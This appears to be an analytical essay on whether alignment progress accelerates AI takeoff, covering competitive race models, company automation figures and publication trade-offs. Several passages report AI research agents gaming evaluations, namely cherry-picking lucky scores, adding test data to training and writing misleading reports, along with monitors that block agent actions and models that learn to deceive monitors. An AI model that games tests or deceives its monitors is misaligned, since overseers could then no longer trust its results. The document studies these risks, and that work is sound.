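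Modeling Cooperation calls such a limit a performance boundary. Companies that care little about safety may already be at the boundary, so a safety advance makes their systems safer because they can't use it to increase performance. Companies that are somewhat careful have been holding performance back, and a small safety advance may lead them to stop. Safety research may therefore help most where companies are least careful, unless it also helps them raise the boundary.

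In this model, better safety knowledge can raise total risk above its original level only if the advance improves safety at every level of performance and the winner of the race depends on performance through one particular formula. Modeling Cooperation thinks this is highly unlikely in practice. It is more plausible that the safety gain shrinks or disappears.

### What a month of waiting is worth

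Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out how much faster companies go when they compete. His model follows three companies through a takeoff that starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company's compute doubles every six months. The company uses 5% of it for safety research, chooses a fixed share for capability research, and serves customers with the rest. At any moment,

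hazard = (danger from using the current system + danger from training a stronger one) × e^(−*S*)

*S* is safety knowledge, which builds up over time and makes every later system less dangerous. A year of safety research at the usual pace adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been.

Without that learning, a slower takeoff would only be more dangerous. Suppose using the systems adds 1 point of hazard a month and training stronger ones adds 10 points in all. A 10-month takeoff then totals 20 points. A 20-month takeoff totals 30, because the company trains the same series of systems but uses them for twice as long. The slower takeoff is safer only if safety research reduces these dangers in the meantime. If research halves the hazard from both use and training, the total is 15.

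Gan defines the "value of a month" as the net reduction in total hazard from one more month of delay. If safety knowledge never grows, this value is negative in his scenario at every speed, so neither competing companies nor an industry-wide rule would slow development. In his main scenario, with competing companies at full speed, another month removes 10.8 points of hazard through extra safety knowledge and adds 2.6 through longer exposure, for a net value of 8.3 points (figures are rounded). When the chance of catastrophe is 75%, removing 8.3 points of hazard lowers it to about 73%.

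A company that finishes a month earlier gains about 2.75% of what it has at stake. Earlier returns provide 0.25%, and better odds of becoming the market leader provide 2.5%. Against this it counts only a third of the added hazard, because the other two companies bear the rest of the industry's losses. It will therefore accept another month of delay only if

value of a month > 3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

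A rule that sets the same research share for all three companies doesn't change any company's odds of leading, and it accounts for the losses of all three. Another month is then worthwhile if its value exceeds 0.25%. The difference between these two thresholds has a large effect on speed.

| Situation | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
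| Three competing companies | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two competing companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five competing companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies, speed matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, any delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

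These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of competition so that three companies would choose to spend half their compute on capability research. The first row is therefore an assumption, and the other rows follow from it. If the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%.

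The 69-month takeoff is close to a halt at first. By the end, a company has about 2,900 times its starting compute, so 0.06% of its compute is more than it had at the start. Gan's common rule also serves the companies' profits rather than the public, since he leaves out everyone else's losses. A rule that counted those losses would probably accept less risk.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to decide the winner. The rows for a weaker or missing prize fit that finding. But Gan's figures don't cleanly separate the effect of the prize from the effect of ignoring other companies' losses, because the two reinforce each other and the share he attributes to each depends on which he removes first. Removing the prize for speed lowers the risk from 75% to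 12%. Keeping the prize but making each company count all the hazard from its own research lowers the risk from 75% to 33%.

### When safety research becomes more productive

Gan also varies how much safety knowledge a month of research produces, which comes closest to the question of faster alignment progress. He reports how much compute the companies spend on capability research in each case. Applying his formula for arrival dates to those figures gives the following takeoff lengths.

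| Productivity of safety research | Takeoff with competition | Risk with competition | Takeoff under a common rule | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the main scenario | 14.6 months | 89% | over 80 months | 7.4% |
| Main scenario | 18 months | 75% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 16.9 months | 66% | 58 months | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 15.6 months | 59% | 50 months | 4.3% |
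| Twice | 14.6 months | 44% | 40 months | 3.5% |

When safety research is more productive than in the main scenario, powerful AI arrives sooner and is less dangerous. If safety research becomes a quarter more productive and the companies keep the same speed, the risk falls from 75% to 63%. But the companies speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the three cases with more productive research, this speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. The offset is partial, like the one Crandall and Graham found among drivers, and well short of the complete offset that Modeling Cooperation describes.

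When safety research becomes twice as productive, competing companies finish about three months sooner, while companies under a common rule finish about 29 months sooner. The competing companies were already hurrying and soon reach the limit of their compute, whereas the companies under the rule had been waiting for safety research. As with a single developer, the date moves most for those most willing to wait, and in Gan's model they also face the lowest remaining risk.

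The effect on competing companies reverses when safety research is least productive. At three quarters of the main scenario's productivity, each company gains too little from a month of waiting, so they all put as much compute as they can into capability research. Raising productivity from there to the main scenario's level lengthens the takeoff from 14.6 to 18 months. A single developer in Binder's model behaves similarly, because it also has little reason to wait when safety research is slow.

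Giving more compute to safety has a similar effect to making the research more productive. If every company gives a quarter of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the risk under competition falls from 75% to 53.6%. The companies put all the rest into capability research and finish about two months sooner. With the same share of compute for safety, a common rule on speed would cut the risk to 4.1%.

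These results depend on several simplifications. In Gan's model, companies choose a research share at the start and never change it, and their safety spending is fixed, so they cannot cut it to compete. He also assumes that the danger ends when takeoff does. If a full-speed takeoff would last less than about 13 months, no level of competition produces the behaviour he assumes in the first row, because longer exposure at each stage cancels most of the safety a company gains by waiting.

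Competing companies that can move compute between safety and performance may also respond differently when compute becomes cheaper. Jensen and colleagues, in whose model *θ* is the size of the alignment tax, find that cheaper compute makes identical competitors safer only if

*θ* < *α* / *β*

Here *α* measures how much safety improves with extra compute, and *β* measures how much performance improves. If both are 0.5, the tax *θ* has to be below 1 for cheaper compute to make disaster less likely. Doubling spending on both safety and performance then multiplies the odds of avoiding disaster by about 1.19 when *θ* is 0.5, but by 0.84 when *θ* is 1.5. Alignment research that lowers the tax can therefore turn cheaper compute from a danger into a benefit. Jensen and colleagues tested this claim with a numerical solver on many sets of values but did not prove it.

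They also find that helping only one developer can backfire. A moderate discount on compute for a somewhat more careful company often makes the race more dangerous, because its rival cuts back on safety to keep up. A very large discount makes the race safer, since the rival can no longer compete and the favoured company can afford to spend heavily on safety.

### When companies can respond to each other

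Real companies watch their rivals and change course, but the companies in Gan's model cannot. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can change speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or of institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no risk while both companies stay at or below the threshold. If either goes beyond it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

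The companies may race, meaning that both always go at full speed, or pace, meaning that they move along the threshold together once they are level. Fudenberg and Koh look for strategies that neither company would gain by abandoning alone. With *α* now the rate at which a company's profit grows with its own capability, and *β* the rate at which the profit falls with its rival's, the result depends on the hazard beyond the threshold:

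- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies race.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing is no longer stable, but pacing is.
- Between the two values, either can be stable. Each company will pace if it expects the other to, and race if it expects a race.

Faster safety progress raises *g* and so lowers both values, which makes pacing easier to sustain. Companies that pace can then develop more quickly, so they have less to gain from racing. For example, suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and the hazard is 0.3 per period at any distance beyond the threshold. The companies all start at the threshold, and dangerous capabilities are 10 steps away.

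| Speed of safety progress (*g*) | Companies race below | Racing is unstable above | Result | Periods to take 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | race | 10 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | race or pace | 10 or 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | pace | 11.1 |

Companies that race have a 95% chance of causing a disaster within those 10 periods, while companies that pace have no chance of causing one. Faster safety progress delays powerful AI when it leads companies to stop racing. Once they are pacing, it makes powerful AI arrive sooner, because the threshold determines their speed.

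This is more encouraging than Gan's result, but racing can remain stable even when safety progress is almost as fast as the companies can go, if the hazard rises gradually with distance beyond the threshold. The result also assumes that the companies know exactly where the threshold is. Real companies don't, and if they overestimate what alignment research has achieved, they may cross it while keeping pace with each other.

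The two models disagree mainly because companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model can reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up, while companies in Gan's can't. Fudenberg and Koh's assumption seems more realistic when there are few companies and each can see what the others are doing. Gan's seems more realistic when a company can hide its progress, or when there are so many rivals that one company's restraint makes little difference to the rest.

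### How people behave in a race

A laboratory game offers some evidence that people respond to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. That chance grew with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

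The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players' general attitudes to risk, measured separately, didn't predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the later rounds among 338 participants in 172 pairs. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. In the two most detailed analyses, the odds were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the baseline case. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this difference was statistically significant in only one of the two analyses. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so other experiments need to confirm them.

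The failed prediction is relevant to risk compensation because cutting the maximum risk from 90% to 60% is a little like a safety advance, and players didn't noticeably respond by taking more risks. If companies behaved the same way, they would keep most of the benefit of better alignment. But unsafe players endangered only themselves, while a reckless AI company also endangers its competitors and the public. Every participant was also in a race, so the experiment can't show how much competition added to the unsafe behaviour.

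The tendency to copy an opponent fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better than Gan's. It suggests that both restraint and recklessness can spread from one competitor to another.

### Agreeing to go slower

In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for developing capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions could catch up. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among the companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

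One company can't reduce the risk much alone in Gan's model. If one of the three cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs from 50% of compute to 35%. They slow down because each now has almost an even chance of the prize and gains slightly less from extra speed. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. Anthropic's planned six-week delay in November was a far smaller step, and smaller steps may not slow rivals at all. Rivals may even speed up if the prize is small compared with the companies' other business.

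Gan also thinks a voluntary promise by all three companies would fail, since each could gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh show how two companies might keep such a promise without a government to enforce it. Each paces for as long as the other does, and both race if either breaks the agreement. This works if both prefer joint pacing to a race and can detect cheating soon enough.

Hidden models make cheating harder to detect. Suppose safety progresses half as fast as AI development could at full speed, and rivals see a company's work only when it deploys a system, a year after building it. A company that secretly races can then build a lead worth half a year of full-speed work before anyone responds. Longer delays make cheating more attractive, but if the hazard is high enough, companies will keep to the pace of safety progress however long the delay, because racing is too dangerous for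 the cheater itself. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as staff from METR, could shorten the delay by revealing progress on internal models, so the first step in Amodei's essay could make the second easier.

Gan considers another way to remove the advantage of cheating, which is for every company to publish its capability findings immediately. Nobody could then get ahead, and in his model all of them would slow to the pace set by the common rule. He warns that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would also read the findings.

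Foreign rivals matter because an agreement among American companies doesn't bind them. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, analysed when states deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. In their analysis, when the competitors are only moderately hostile or the lagging state isn't very capable, the lagging state doesn't use the technology unless it catches up. The leader may then have time to wait for better alignment methods, as long as it keeps its lead.

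Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Each company promises to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The Accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan therefore expects it not to change the speed of the race, and turning the same promises into law wouldn't either.

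The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They might use these meetings to agree on a pace, but Gan notes that this kind of cooperation could raise competition-law concerns.

In Gan's model, audits can reduce risk only by getting companies to do more or better safety research, and the companies use part of the gain to move faster. He doesn't model what happens when an auditor finds a serious fault. Such a finding could delay a particular system, as OpenAI's own tests delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, even though the Accord sets no speed limit.

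## Does earlier deployment make takeoff faster?

In Gan's model of competition, companies speed up takeoff by giving more of their compute to capability research. They might speed it up further by letting AI agents do the research. A company that trusts its agents can give them more of the work and check less of it, so research goes faster. Better alignment could increase that trust and so shorten takeoff through internal deployment alone, before any customer sees the system.

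### Why companies need aligned researchers

In *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, Yegon Kim argues that companies will need alignment research to build automated researchers, because research is hard to evaluate and an AI system can find many ways to exploit an evaluation. Suppose a company rewards an agent for finding training methods that raise test scores. The agent could try 200 methods and report the one that scored best by chance, or add test questions to the training data. If staff have to repeat every experiment to catch this, the agent saves them little time. Alignment work that gets the agent to report honestly makes it a useful researcher, even if its ideas are no better.

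Kim therefore thinks that failing to align automated researchers could be a good outcome. The first ones would probably be too weak to do serious harm. They might try to deceive their evaluators, but people would catch them fairly easily and decide they were useless, which would give society longer to prepare.

If agents write misleading reports like those Greenblatt described and no one notices, a company might keep using the agents and build its next model on false results.

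Companies also have their own reasons to fix the problem. Agents that cheat or flatter their users also hold up capability research and many other kinds of work that companies want to automate, as Joe Carlsmith points out in the fifth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* Carlsmith, the philosopher whose move to Anthropic prompted Wei Dai's argument, therefore expects companies to put a lot of effort into evaluating AI work. If he is right, a safety researcher who makes automated researchers more honest brings takeoff forward only by the extra time companies would have needed to do it themselves.

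### What human checks cost

Suppose a research cycle takes people 50 days. They spend 40 days designing, running and analysing experiments, and 10 days checking the results and deciding what to do next. If AI agents do the first part ten times faster, it takes 4 days. People still need 10 days for the second part, so the whole cycle takes 14 days and runs about 3.6 times faster.

If the company trusts its agents enough to halve the checks, the cycle takes 9 days, which is about 5.6 times faster than the original. Better agents alone couldn't achieve this, because even if they worked instantly, the 10 days of checking would remain and the cycle would be only five times faster.

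Trust also makes the next improvement in AI more valuable. The table shows the effect of increasing the agents' speed from ten times human speed to twenty times.

| Days of human checking | Research speed, agents at 10 times | Research speed, agents at 20 times | Gain from the faster agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 times | 4.2 times | 17% |
| 5 | 5.6 times | 7.1 times | 29% |
| 2.5 | 7.7 times | 11.1 times | 44% |
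| 0 | 12.5 times | 25 times | 100% |

Takeoff is a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Human checks weaken this loop. When humans check all of the agents' work, agents that work twice as fast make research only 17% faster.

Checks also catch mistakes, and a missed mistake can waste a whole cycle. If the original checks catch every mistake, halving them saves time only if fewer than about 36% of cycles then fail and have to restart. A company with unreliable agents should therefore keep its checks, and alignment is part of what makes dropping them sensible.

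Things other than people's time, such as computing time, may also slow research. If each cycle included another 20 days to run experiments on the company's chips, halving the time spent on checks would shorten the cycle only from 34 days to 29.

### How far the chain held in 2026

AI companies have given their models much more of their research. Anthropic rates its AI research tasks on a scale from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts of a task under close direction. It wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

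Much of the checking is now automatic. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. One monitor examined every action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000. Another flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those reached a person. These figures exclude the checks that staff make on their own agents' work.

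The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This resembles the worked example, and it gives Anthropic a reason to want a model whose code needs less review.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI also reported 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, rather than how many researchers the agents could replace.

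The companies reported all these figures about themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure automation and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The figures also don't separate greater trust in AI from greater AI capability. Anthropic may have given Claude more work mainly because it became more capable, so the rise to 26% doesn't show how much alignment contributed.

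Evidence that research got faster is weaker still. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. In May 2026, METR criticised a different staff survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. But METR also criticised the report for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

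### Whether the loop sustains itself

Faster research would shorten takeoff most if progress kept accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that continues even if companies add no more staff or training compute. In their model it happens when

*a* × *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the return to research, or how much algorithms improve as research effort grows. *b* is how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable, and *c* is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve.

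Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *a* is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They put *c* at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The loop therefore sustains itself if *b* is above 1/6.5, meaning each extra point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15%.

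Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain over a period when its models rose by about 16 points. That is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) − 1), which was not yet enough to make the loop self-sustaining. On these figures, each improvement leads to another about 56% as large, so the whole series adds up to about 2.3 times the first improvement. An alignment advance that speeds up research could still shorten takeoff noticeably, but it wouldn't start a runaway process.

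Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold, but they also think the gain per point is growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

If the company trusts its agents enough to check their work less, the loop could cross the 15% threshold even if its models keep improving at the same rate. Suppose the agents in the worked example double in speed with every two points on the index, and nothing except human checking limits research. Each point then speeds up research by about 8% with 10 days of checking, 13% with 5 days and 20% with 2.5 days.

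A shortage of chips or data might still prevent this. Takeoff might also come in spurts if AI speeds up the parts of research that are easy to verify, such as making models run more efficiently, and progress then stalls because AI can't improve the rest.

People may not notice when the AI self-improvement loop becomes self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that improvements can start to amplify each other before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without this amplification.

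### When the agents do alignment research

A shorter takeoff leaves less time for alignment research, but the AI agents that shorten it can also do that research. Carlsmith compares two feedback loops, one in which AI labour makes AI more capable and one in which it makes people better at keeping AI safe. He fears that the first loop will speed up while the second still depends on "slow, scarce humans".

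He therefore wants to build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly, and that it could then do the remaining work much faster than people. On this view, the trust that speeds up capability research also makes rapid alignment research possible.

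Whether alignment research keeps up with capability research depends partly on how easily people can evaluate it. Carlsmith thinks capability research benefits from many clear numerical measures. Much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people evaluate fairly well. But some is conceptual, such as judging whether a plan for controlling superintelligence would work, and people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing. He hopes automated experimental research will produce better ways to evaluate conceptual work.

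We can extend the worked example by assuming that human work takes up half of an alignment research cycle and 20% of a capability research cycle, and that agents do the rest ten times faster.

| Human checking | Capability research | Alignment research | Alignment progress per unit of capability progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 3.6 times faster | 1.8 times faster | 51% of the level without AI |
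| Halved in both | 5.6 times faster | 3.3 times faster | 60% |
| Halved only in capability research | 5.6 times faster | 1.8 times faster | 33% |
| Halved only in alignment research | 3.6 times faster | 3.3 times faster | 93% |

Alignment research falls behind capability research in every row, even though the same agents do both. Trusting the agents more helps alignment research catch up if people can safely check less of it, but puts it further behind if they can safely reduce checks only on capability research. The second case seems more likely at first, because an error in conceptual alignment work may go unnoticed until it does harm.

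### What automated alignment researchers have done

Agents already do well at alignment problems that have a clear test. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported an experiment on ten faults, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to improve a small model. They repeated these steps:

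1. An agent studied earlier research and the other agents' results, then wrote up a new method before testing it.
2. A monitor read the agent's code and rejected methods that broke the rules, for example by using test data.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety tests, and disqualified the method if general ability had clearly fallen.

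The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

score = (new result − old result) / (perfect result − old result)

A model that was honest in 60% of cases before training and 80% afterwards would score 50%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that produced no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reports that the agents achieved 85% of the possible improvement for deception, compared with 20% for human researchers.

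For comparison, 28 experienced human researchers proposed ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts.

A second experiment was closer to what might happen during takeoff, because a weaker model worked on a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

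These results show that agents can make rapid progress when people have already defined and measured a fault. Wen, Qiu and colleagues found something similar in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, where agents outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Neither experiment shows that agents can find the illegible problems that worry Wei Dai.

The fixes may also have made the models less capable. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten main cases, sometimes by about 10 percentage points, but the test was too small for losses of that size to disqualify a method. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by retesting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but none of the reported results came from those attempts.

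Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may still improve more slowly than capability. Their agents could test an idea in about half an hour, but some faults may appear only when a model works for days. OpenAI also says it cannot assume that alignment and safety will keep pace with more capable systems.

The agents help only if companies use them for alignment. According to Raj, Anthropic spent about 6% of its AI research compute on safety in a sample week in July, and safety's share of the compute for research done by AI was about 12%. Anthropic cautions that some safety research needs a lot of human time but little compute.

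A company could also pause capability research and give all its agents alignment work. Suppose its chips can run 15,000 agents, each doing the work of a human researcher 15 times as fast. In a one-month pause, they could do as much work as 15,000 people do in 15 months. But the company would need a lead of at least a month to do this without falling behind, and it could lose that lead if a rival stole its model. The agents might also produce results faster than people could check them.

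### Whether an early start makes takeoff gradual

Earlier deployment might also make takeoff slower, for much the same reason as in Christiano's overhang argument. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs the case for this view, which its two writers attributed to OpenAI. Neither of them worked there or fully accepted the argument, which has four steps:

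1. A slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast one with sudden jumps, because safety research and governments have time to respond, and each generation of AI can help align the next.
2. Takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts soon, while there are few leading companies and little spare compute.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it, as Christiano also argued.
4. People can get through an early, slow takeoff safely.

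On this view, a late, slow takeoff would be safer still, but waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, for instance because spare chips pile up or because more companies join the race and find it harder to cooperate. An early start is therefore worthwhile only if it brings powerful AI forward by no more than a moderate amount, or makes takeoff much longer. Companies must also be able to slow down once tests reveal a serious danger.

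One reader objected that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. The reader imagined two possible worlds:

- In the first, fast takeoff is possible and alignment is very hard. Moving faster cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1% to 0%.
- In the second, overhangs matter a lot and alignment is merely tricky. Moving faster raises the chance of survival from 5% to 50%.

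If the two worlds are equally likely, moving faster raises the overall chance from 3% to 25%, so the reader favoured it. Almost all of this gain depends on the guess that an early start would save humanity in nearly half of cases in the second world. If an early start raised the chance there only from 5% to 5.5%, moving faster would be worthwhile only if the second world were more than twice as likely as the first.

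Human checks also create an overhang, which Krueger thinks could be larger than the one from spare chips. In the worked example, a company that keeps full checks until its agents reach twenty times human speed, and then drops all the checks, immediately makes its research about six times faster. If it drops them when the agents reach ten times human speed, research becomes 3.5 times faster at first, and its speed doubles later. Dropping the checks earlier therefore makes the acceleration smoother, but also starts it sooner, when people know less about aligning the agents.

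Deployment can also add to the resources that drive takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue pays for more chips and data, and these produce better AI. If this loop is strong, selling AI early would use up spare chips now but pay for many more later. Powerful AI could then arrive much sooner without a slower takeoff to make up for it.

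### What would decide between them

Companies could test the feedback loop by measuring how much faster their research gets with each new model. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to measure how much more capable models raise productivity, and want companies to publish how much compute they spend on AI researchers. If companies also recorded how long people spend checking agents' work, outsiders could see whether research was speeding up because agents had improved or because people had come to trust them. A gain well above 15% per point would support the hypothesis that trust shortens takeoff.

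Companies could run the same trials separately on capability and alignment research to see whether Carlsmith's second loop keeps up with the first. The trials would need to include conceptual problems as well as faults for which a test already exists. If alignment research speeds up at least as much as takeoff does, people will have done as much of it by the end of takeoff as they would have in a slower one.

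The overhang argument is harder to test, but pauses offer some evidence. The argument predicts that a company that pauses will quickly return to its earlier trend, because waiting mostly stores up progress for later. If the company instead stays behind by the length of the pause, there was little overhang. The pauses of 2026 lasted only days or weeks, too short to show the difference clearly.

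## Whether to publish alignment results

A company that finds a better way to align its systems can keep it private, share it with a few other organisations, or publish it. If it publishes, other developers may deploy sooner, deploy later, or deploy safer systems on the same schedule. The outcome depends on what they learn from the result and whether they were waiting for it before deploying.

### Four kinds of result

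An alignment result can give developers a technique that works, demonstrate a failure, provide a way to measure alignment, or show how hard the problem is. The table shows how each kind of result would probably affect a careful developer, which deploys once the estimated risk of catastrophe falls to 1%, and a careless one, which deploys at 10%.

| Published result | Careful developer deploys | Careless developer deploys |
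|---|---|---|
| Technique that works | sooner, at the same risk, if it was waiting for safety | often on the same date, at lower risk if it uses the technique |
| Demonstration of failure | later | on the same date, unless customers or governments react |
| Way of measuring alignment | sooner if its system passes, later if it fails | on the same date, unless someone requires the test |
| Evidence that alignment is hard | later, unless waiting now seems useless | on the same date, unless its estimate rises above 10% |

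Suppose a demonstration shows that a common training method teaches models to deceive their monitors, and both developers raise their estimates of the risk from their systems from 0.8% to 1.6%. If research reduces the risk by 10% a year, the careful developer waits another 4.7 years, while the careless one still deploys at once. Publication can still affect the careless developer by making the problem clear to customers, who can refuse to buy the system, and to governments, which can forbid it.

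A careless developer also has little reason to run a new test voluntarily. But European law already requires evaluations that match the state of the art, so developers may have to run a test once it is published.

Evidence that alignment is hard can persuade a developer to delay deployment or to stop waiting. It raises the developer's estimate of the risk, which is a reason to wait. But if it also shows that further research will be slow, waiting achieves less. Suppose a developer follows Binder's model, faces a background risk of 1% a year and has a system with a 20% risk of misalignment. It should wait almost eight years if research cuts the misalignment risk by 10% a year, but deploy at once if research cuts it by only 2% a year.

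### When publishing a technique changes the date

In each of the following three cases, someone publishes a technique that halves the risk from a system, the careless developer adopts it, and research reduces the remaining risk by 10% a year. In the first two cases, the developer waits to deploy until the risk is 10%. In the third, it would deploy now at any risk.

| Case | Without publication | With publication |
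|---|---|---|
| Risk is 25%, developer waits | deploys in 9.2 years, at 10% | deploys in 2.2 years, at 10% |
| Risk is 12%, developer waits | deploys in 1.8 years, at 10% | deploys now, at 6% |
| Risk is 25%, developer won't wait | deploys now, at 25% | deploys now, at 12.5% |

In the first case, the system arrives seven years sooner and is no safer. That does harm if people would have used the seven years well. Suppose the system also carries a risk that the developer doesn't count, which is 10% today and falls by 5% a year. Publication then raises this risk at deployment from 6.3% to 8.9%. In the third case, publication doesn't affect the uncounted risk and reduces the known risk by 12.5 percentage points.

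A researcher who faces a 25% risk should publish unless the developer is more than about 83% likely to wait. Publishing is also better in the second case, because it lowers the known risk by four percentage points and raises the uncounted risk by less than one.

Secrecy has to last a long time to delay deployment. If the inventors in the first case withhold their technique for a year, the risk has fallen to about 22.6% by the time they publish. The technique halves it to 11.3%, and the developer deploys 1.2 years later, on the same date as if they had published immediately. In the third case, a year of secrecy means people spend that year with a system twice as dangerous as it needed to be. A researcher who expects somebody else to publish the same technique within a year or two gains little by withholding it.

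### What rivals learn about each other

Publication can also reveal how far a company has progressed. For example, rivals could learn from OpenAI's account of how it made its long-running model behave that OpenAI had a model able to work alone for very long periods.

Gan found that competing companies would slow down if they all published their capability findings immediately, because nobody could then get ahead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) studied a different kind of openness, in which teams know how strong their rivals are but don't share what makes them strong. They found that this knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

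In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety costs performance, so its score is

score = *c* − *s*

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

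Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions:

- With no information, no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. Each chooses a safety level of *μ* / (*en*).
- With private information, each team knows only its own capability. It chooses *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1).
- With public information, every team knows every capability. The winner chooses Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

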